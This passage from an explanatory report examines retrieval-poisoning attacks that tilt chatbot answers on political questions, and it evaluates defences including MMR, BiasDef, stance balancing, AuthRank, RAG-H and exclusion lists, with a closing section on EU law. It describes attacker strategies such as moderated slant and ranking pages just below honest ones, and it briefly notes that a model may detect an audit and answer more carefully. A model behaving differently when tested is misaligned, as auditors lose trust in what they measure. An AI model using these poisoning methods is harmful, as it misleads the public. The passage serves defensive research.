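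The system can also change during an audit. Grok 4.3 stopped adapting to liberal users on abortion but kept adapting to conservative ones, and Timoneda notes that an average bias score would not have shown the change. Hagar warns that a model's name may not always refer to the same underlying model. He recommends running the conditions in random order, so that an unannounced update affects them all alike. If an auditor asks every "before" question in May and every "after" question in June, and the model is updated in between, they can't tell whether the campaign or the update changed the answers.

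Hidden retrieval is harder to work around. During GDI's test, Claude Sonnet 5 searched the web in two ways, only one of which produced citations, so the testers had to infer some of its sources from the wording of its answers. Hagar solves this by putting the models into an open system where the researcher sets the instructions, notes and search results. This allows clean comparisons, but nobody outside the laboratory uses that system.

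A model might also detect a test, for example from two hundred neatly worded policy questions in a row, and answer more carefully than usual. If it is equally careful with and without the suspect sources, the audit will understate the tilt. Auditors can reduce this risk by using questions from real conversations, as Waight and colleagues did, and scattering them among unrelated requests.

### The cost of a false accusation

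Nearly every sign of a coordinated attack is also a sign of a well-organized campaign. As a normal part of campaigning, charities, trade unions, churches and industry groups publish true, one-sided material in bulk, often with shared wording and on the same day.

Attacks are probably much rarer than sincere campaigns, so even a good detector would mostly flag innocent people. Suppose software examines 1,000 groups of similar one-sided pages, of which 10 are attacks and the rest are sincere campaigns. If it catches 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 5% of the campaigns, it flags 9 attacks and about 50 campaigns, so roughly 85% of the groups it flags are innocent.

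Tracing tools introduce their own errors. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence scores could lead to "unwarranted blame", and their results show that a page can rank highly just because it mentions the right name. A charity wrongly labeled as a propaganda front could lose donors and its place in search results, and readers would no longer see a true argument. Real propagandists could then cite the mistake whenever someone accused them.

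Investigators can limit the damage by claiming only what they have established. They need a removal test to say that 40 pages moved the answers by 0.3, and they can say this without accusing anyone. They need ownership records to say that one company runs all 40 sites. They need evidence of intent, such as the leaked plans of the Social Design Agency, to say that the company did it to change what chatbots tell people. Before publishing this last claim, they should ask the accused for an explanation, since a shared press release can account for much of what looks coordinated.

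An attacker could also exploit a careless detector. To suppress a rival's argument, they could copy the rival's articles onto a hundred throwaway sites and then report the network. The duplicate text and sudden burst of publication would be real, and only evidence of who controlled the copies would indicate that the rival wasn't responsible.

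## Defences and what they cost

A defence against directional bias attacks has to run on every question, including the great majority that no attacker has targeted, so it has drawbacks even when there is no attack. The system may throw away useful documents, refuse questions it could have answered, or give fringe views more space than they deserve. Tracing poisoned texts avoids most of these drawbacks, but it begins only after someone has noticed a bias in the answers.

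### Why common filters fail

Most existing filters look for flaws in the text, and a well-written one-sided passage has none. Fact-checking software found support for a larger share of the checkable claims in Wu and Saxena's attack passages than in ordinary pages, so making the software stricter would probably cause it to reject honest pages before the attack passages.

Filters for unnatural text usually measure perplexity, which is how improbable a passage is according to a language model. They catch gibberish and the clumsy repetition that some attackers use to raise a page's rank. But attack passages written by one language model are also probable according to others. According to Wu and Saxena, *Topic-FlipRAG* reports that perplexity filters, random masking and paraphrasing all failed to stop its attack.

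Other systems, such as TrustRAG, group the retrieved texts by similarity and treat those outside the main groups as suspicious. Yang and colleagues point out that one-sided passages are on topic and can fall into the same groups as legitimate ones.

Telling a model to be critical takes little effort, but Wu and Saxena found that answers still followed the passages. Their test was a little unfair to the idea, because they told the models to think critically and reach their own conclusion but didn't mention that someone might have skewed the passages. Yang and colleagues tried a more specific warning, which helped slightly.

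Re-ranking for varied content does better. The standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), picks documents one at a time. For each candidate *d*, it weighs similarity to the question *q* against similarity to the closest document already in the selected set *S*:

$$\lambda\,\text{sim}(d,q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{d'\in S}\text{sim}(d,d')$$

With *λ* at 0.5, the usual setting, maximal marginal relevance (MMR) gives equal weight to a document's relevance and to the penalty for resembling documents already selected. The penalty applies to similar content rather than similar conclusions, so MMR can select an article about struggling restaurants and another about teenage unemployment even if both oppose a higher minimum wage.

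In Wu and Saxena's tests, MMR and two related methods cut the attacker's share of the retrieved passages almost fivefold when there were five or ten attack passages per question, but more than 19% still got through. MMR also dropped 47% to 65% of the relevant honest passages. With MMR, answers leaned only about a third less than in an undefended system.

### BiasDef

Wu and Saxena's own defence, BiasDef, turns the attacker's needs against them. Attack passages must be more relevant than honest ones to get onto the list, and they must share a lean to have any effect. BiasDef searches for a group with both properties:

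1. Retrieve more passages than the model will receive. The tests used 20 candidates for five places.
2. Give each passage two numbers, its similarity to the question and its polarization score.
3. Try each possible cut-off on similarity, and compare the polarization scores below it with those above it.
4. Choose the cut-off at which the two sides differ most, and discard everything above it.
5. Give the model the five most relevant passages that remain.

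The comparison in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. If *L(y)* and *R(y)* are the shares of passages with score *y* below and above the cut-off, it is

$$\text{KL}(L\,\Vert\,R)=\sum_y L(y)\log\frac{L(y)}{R(y)}$$

Suppose a system retrieves 20 passages on the minimum wage, each either for or against it. The eight most relevant consist of seven attack passages against it and one honest passage for it. The other 12 are evenly split.

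| Cut-off | Below (for / against) | Above (for / against) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 6 least relevant | 3 / 3 | 4 / 10 | 0.10 |
| After the 12 least relevant | 6 / 6 | 1 / 7 | 0.41 |
| After the 16 least relevant | 6 / 10 | 1 / 3 | 0.04 |

BiasDef would choose the middle cut-off and remove all seven attack passages. It would also remove the legitimate passage mixed in with them, which was one of the most relevant on the list.

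In the tests, BiasDef reduced the lean in answers 5.1-fold for Llama 3, 6.3-fold for DeepSeek and 8.6-fold for GPT-4.1. On the Reddit discussions the reduction was only 2.5-fold, leaving 40% of the lean in place. For more than 70% of questions, BiasDef kept every attack passage out of the retrieved results. But when each question had five or ten attack passages, on average about one in five retrieved passages still came from the attacker. BiasDef added about half a second per question.

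Without an attack, recall of relevant passages fell from 0.64 to 0.56, a loss of one useful passage in eight, because step 4 always produces a cut-off, even when there is nothing to remove. Wu and Saxena observe that every defence they tested loses some recall in this way. Since attackers target few questions, most users would lose useful passages without any benefit.

### An attacker who tones it down

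Wu and Saxena prove that BiasDef makes no errors if every attack passage is more relevant than every honest one. Their own attack doesn't meet that condition, because between 3.6% and 16% of its passages failed to outrank all the honest ones. For less tidy cases they prove an upper limit on the error rate. With *n* passages to examine, the limit is proportional to

$$\frac{n^{-2/5}}{\chi^2}$$

where *χ²* measures how far the polarization scores of honest and attack passages differ. The limit falls slowly as *n* grows, and halving it takes almost six times as many passages. With 20 candidates it promises little.

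Wu and Saxena conclude from the *χ²* in the formula that an attacker can't succeed by moderating the slant, because a stronger slant is easier to detect and a weaker one does less damage. They didn't test this, and a rough calculation suggests that an attacker has more room to succeed this way than they think.

Suppose both groups' scores follow bell curves with the same spread *σ*, and their averages are a distance *δ* apart. Then

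$$\chi^2=e^{\delta^2/\sigma^2}-1$$

If the attacker halves the slant from 2*σ* to *σ*, each passage does half as much damage. But *χ²* falls from about 54 to 1.7, which makes the limit on BiasDef's errors about 31 times looser. The attacker could make up the lost damage by adding more passages, since four half-slanted passages on a list of five move its average as far as two fully slanted ones. The theorem doesn't rule out such an attack, though a looser limit doesn't prove that it would get past BiasDef.

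Wu and Saxena also argue that an attacker would need to know the honest passages precisely to evade BiasDef, and that their attacker doesn't. This is reasonable for a private database, but on the open web anyone can read the competing pages, and many chatbots cite them. An attacker who knew the honest pages could place slanted ones slightly below them in relevance. BiasDef might then cut between the two groups and discard the honest pages. Nobody seems to have tried this.

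### Stance balancing

Yang and colleagues' software always gives the model two documents in favour, two against and one neutral, without trying to identify which are the attacker's.

A small, 355-million-parameter model labels the 20 most relevant documents by stance. The software then works down the ranking to fill a quota for each stance. If the top 20 don't fill the quotas, it continues down to the 50th document, then fills any remaining places with the next most relevant documents of any stance. The developer also adds instructions telling the answering model that one position may be overrepresented and that it should weigh the strongest evidence on each side.

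The classifier correctly labelled 90.5% of the attack documents, on topics it hadn't seen in training. It was best at recognizing neutral documents. Most of its mistakes confused "for" with "against", which are the worst mistakes here because the document then takes a place meant for the other side. At least one of the five selected documents had the wrong label for 30% of questions in the "for" attack and 23% in the "against" attack.

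To find out which part of the defence did the work, Yang and colleagues tested balancing and the warning separately:

| Attack and poisoning share | No defence | Warning only | Balancing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "For", 14.4% | +0.297 | +0.167 | +0.053 | −0.005 |
| "For", 18.9% | +0.373 | +0.256 | +0.153 | +0.024 |
| "Against", 14.4% | −0.234 | −0.215 | +0.048 | −0.034 |
| "Against", 18.9% | −0.325 | −0.291 | +0.038 | +0.019 |

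Balancing alone removed between 0.186 and 0.287 of the lean, and the warning alone removed between 0.019 and 0.130. The warning can't supply arguments that are missing from the documents. It also reduced the lean noticeably less in the "against" attack than in the "for" attack, and the experiment doesn't show why.

About one in five documents in the balanced lists was still an attack document. In the "against" attack, MMR let fewer through (0.90 per question, compared with 0.99 for balanced lists), but its answers leaned −0.148, while those from balanced lists leaned +0.038. Counting poisoned documents is therefore a poor way to judge a defence. In the "for" attack, the two methods' scores were too close to distinguish.

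Without an attack, the full defence did almost no measurable harm. On a five-point scale, a grading model rated the answers slightly more relevant with the defence than without it (4.88 against 4.72), and about equally accurate and well supported. Labelling 20 documents took 89 milliseconds on a graphics processor, or 1.5% of the time the model needed to write its answer. On an ordinary processor it took nearly a second.

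The quotas sometimes fail. In 2.4% of the tests, the software found no neutral document among the top 50. The classifier also misclassified the two passages that defended electronic voting machines by attacking online voting. As a result, the "balanced" list held four documents for, none against and one neutral, and the number of the attacker's documents rose from three to four. An attacker who knew about this weakness could write every passage to support a policy only by condemning the alternatives.

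Quotas also don't control the quality of the arguments. An attacker could publish two strong articles for a policy and two weak ones against it, all closely matched to the question. The classifier would label every document correctly, but the model would receive a stronger case for the policy than against it. Yang and colleagues tested attackers who publish on only one side.

### False balance on settled questions

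Suppose someone asks a chatbot that uses this defence whether the measles vaccine is safe. Of the 50 documents it retrieves, 46 support the vaccine, two are neutral and two oppose it. The software searches all 50 if necessary to find the two opposing documents, then includes both among the five it passes to the model. They make up 4% of the retrieved documents but 40% of what the model receives. An attacker would only need to get two pages into the top 50, at any rank.

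Journalists have long faced the same problem, known as false balance, when they give a fringe view equal time. Yang and colleagues avoid it by using only contested questions, but a chatbot in actual use would need a way to tell which questions are contested.

Software that sorts contested questions from settled ones would have to be very accurate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 questions are truly contested, and the software sorts 95% of each kind correctly. It would give balanced answers to about 48 contested questions and about 48 settled ones, so half of its balanced answers would be false balance.

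The warning in the model's instructions partly addresses this, because it requires balance only if the question is "genuinely contested". But the model has to judge that from a list with two documents on each side, without knowing that the original count was 46 to two. A developer could include the count, but an attacker can inflate it by publishing more pages.

Wu and Saxena have a better reply in principle, because they measure bias from the unattacked answer. If that answer strongly supports the vaccine, it doesn't count as biased. But BiasDef has no access to the unattacked answer. It removes tight groups of relevant pages that agree with each other, and on a settled question the most relevant honest pages may form such a group. Wu and Saxena tested it on controversial questions, general factual questions and Reddit threads, but didn't measure this risk separately.

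A quota could instead match the balance of opinion among reliable sources, perhaps nine to one on vaccines. That would avoid false balance, but only if the developer can tell which sources are reliable.

### Scoring sources by their support

Jia, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *AuthRank*, propose calculating reliability from the way documents support one another. Their method, which they first called RAGRank, adapts PageRank, the formula Google used to rank web pages by the links pointing to them. Security reports rarely link to each other, so a language model compares pairs of similar documents and judges how far the newer one continues the older one. If it does, the software records a link from the newer document to the older. Each document *i* then gets the score

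$$\alpha_i=\frac{1-\beta}{n}+\beta\sum_{j\to i}\frac{w_{ji}}{\sum_k w_{jk}}\,\alpha_j$$

where *n* is the number of documents, *w* is the strength of a link, and *β* is 0.85. Every document starts with a small equal amount, and the rest comes from the documents that link to it. Support from a high-scoring document counts for more. The software then lowers the scores of old documents and raises those of authors with a good record.

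When someone asks a question, the system retrieves twice as many texts as it needs and keeps the higher-scoring half. On a standard set of factual questions, each with one to five false documents, this improved accuracy by about 10% to 15% in most cases.

Jia and colleagues also tried five questions about hacking groups, planting ten false texts for each. One set attributed Cozy Bear, a Russian group, to China, a rare direct test of planted attribution. The system answered that the group was Russian, relying on a Wikipedia text that scored 0.92, while the best false text scored 0.31. It got three of the other questions right and declined to answer the last, for which it had retrieved only false texts. With five questions and about 300 excerpts, the test illustrates the method but is too small to show how often it works.

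The method's main drawback is that it penalises new information. A true report from an unknown researcher has no support yet, so it gets the same low score as a planted one. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that this matters in security, where the first report of a threat is often the most valuable, but they didn't measure how many true reports the method would suppress.

They also assume that the attacker ignores the scoring system. In the invented attack on a port, three news sites reprinted a post that blamed group B. If the software links each reprint to the post and to nothing else, the post's basic score is

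$$1+3\times 0.85=3.55$$

times that of an honest report that nobody has followed up. The formula rewards the copying that made the accusation look credible in the first place. One-sided poisoning is harder still, because true statements really do agree with honest documents. Jia and colleagues already saw false texts gain links to clean ones because they contained some accurate facts.

### A defence that often declines to answer

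Ceraku, in *RAG-H*, combines several checks in a system for security teams. The system gives each document a trust score on arrival, based on its source, format and any digital signature, and rejects those with low scores. At retrieval, it favors documents that other documents support. It also deletes lines that look like hidden instructions and sends uncertain cases to a human analyst.

In a test with 300 threat documents, 90 of them poisoned, the typical share of retrieved documents that were poisoned fell from about 60% to 40%, or from three to two of the five documents retrieved per question.

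Accuracy also fell, more with poisoned documents than without them. Ceraku explains that the system often declined to answer and the test counted each refusal as an error. She considers this a good trade-off because a wrong answer could lead a team to block the wrong computer or blame the wrong group. That may well be right for a security team with analysts on duty. But a member of the public who asks a chatbot about the minimum wage has no analyst to consult, and a chatbot that refused every question with conflicting sources would be useless for political questions.

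### Excluding sources

Blocking known propaganda sites is simpler than scoring every document. GDI proposes that chatbots exclude sites run by hostile states from their searches, using a list regularly updated with new sites. In GDI's trial on Claude, this barely changed how often answers agreed with the false claims, and GDI calls such a list a partial solution. It also accepts that a chatbot can quote a state-run site harmlessly if it names the source and adds context, which suggests that labelling sources could prevent some of the harm without removing any sites.

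Developers can exclude sources from training too. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Latvian company Tilde built an open model for 34 European languages. Tilde first removed websites on several blacklists, some of which target propaganda sites banned by authorities such as Latvia's media regulator, but still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the Russian text. This fits the finding by Waight and colleagues that most copies of Chinese state news were on sites other than the known government and news outlets.

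So they used software to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary, then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

The method is crude because it selects text by subject, not stance. A Russian exile's report on the war and a memoir by a gay writer from Moscow both use much of the same vocabulary as Kremlin articles on the same subjects. The model will have learned about these subjects mainly from text in other languages, which may tilt its answers in Russian in a different direction. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model's grammar, reading comprehension and knowledge, but those tests would not show such a tilt.

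### Who decides what to exclude

Whoever controls an exclusion list has much of the power that an attacker wants. They can change what millions of people read by adding a line to a file, and users can't notice that a source is missing if they have never heard of it. The list also depends on a definition of what to exclude, which can change. In the data that Li and colleagues used, the 2025 labels included Voice of America among controlled state media for the first time. A chatbot that blocked every outlet in that group would have dropped it immediately.

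EU governments adopt the list of banned Russian outlets in a published regulation, which courts can interpret. *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine*, a page by Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, records that the EU added eight outlets in February 2025. By contrast, a private company's list need not have published criteria, a right of appeal or an end date. Publishing such a list would help wrongly listed sites to object, but it would also show propagandists which of their sites to replace.

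A narrower criterion would reduce the danger. A developer could exclude sites for concealing who runs them or impersonating others, rather than for the opinions they express. Investigators can establish both from ownership records. Openly partisan sites would stay, and the system would have to handle their slant in other ways.

### What AI companies say they do

Nilsson-Julien asked five companies about the Demos audit, in which their models had cited a fake Russian human rights group. Mistral said it continuously invests in detecting and preventing disinformation. It also distinguished the raw model in the audit from its product Vibe Work, which has built-in reasoning and scans the material it receives. OpenAI said it has teams dedicated to disrupting covert influence operations and low-credibility sources.

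A person familiar with Anthropic said the company has a threat intelligence team for the same purpose, and that Claude is meant to present a range of perspectives, particularly when a source may have an agenda. Google and xAI hadn't replied by publication.

These statements describe the company's efforts, but none includes a list of excluded sources or a measurement of how far its defences reduce tilt. Stopping an influence operation that uses ChatGPT to write propaganda also doesn't keep ChatGPT from drawing on propaganda it finds on the web.

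### What EU law requires

EU law approaches the problem from two directions, by banning certain sources and by regulating large services.

The Council of the European Union (2022) made it illegal for operators to broadcast content from listed Russian outlets, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" its broadcast. In its guidance, the European Commission (2026) applies the ban to search engines, social media and hosting services as well as broadcasters. When discussing journalists who quote banned outlets in good faith, the Commission adds that people should read the ban in light of its purpose of fighting propaganda.

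The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took a broad view of who counts as an operator. Its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber)* (2026) concerns three people in Germany whom prosecutors accuse of posting RT videos on a free, donation-funded website. Guidance from the European Commission (2023) had limited the term to commercial or professional activity, but the Court included anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public. Eunews (2026) reports that this covers unpaid activity too.

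This reasoning could plausibly apply to a chatbot that reproduces an RT article for a user in Germany. It is less clear whether it covers a chatbot that mentions RT's claim in order to rebut it, or a model that memorized the article in training. The case concerned a website, so these questions remain open. The ban also covers only named outlets, so it doesn't apply to one-sided articles from anyone else, and a propaganda network can open new sites faster than governments can name them.

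The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, regulates the service that gives the answers instead of the sources it uses. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, a category for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with extra duties, which include assessing and reducing systemic risks, such as those to elections, public security and fundamental rights. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* lists further duties, such as independent audits and data access for approved researchers, and gives the maximum fine as 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

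The law doesn't require a stance score or any other particular defence. An accurate but one-sided answer isn't illegal content, so OpenAI would have to consider it as a risk to elections or public security, and would make the first assessment of its severity. Access to data may matter more, because outside researchers currently can't tell how many users receive answers that rely on a known campaign.

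The designation also covers retrieved sources more clearly than training data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, write that the duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, so they clearly cover a planted page that the chatbot retrieves. OpenAI's duties are less clear when the model absorbed a bias in training, although Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission can also investigate related systems where applicable.
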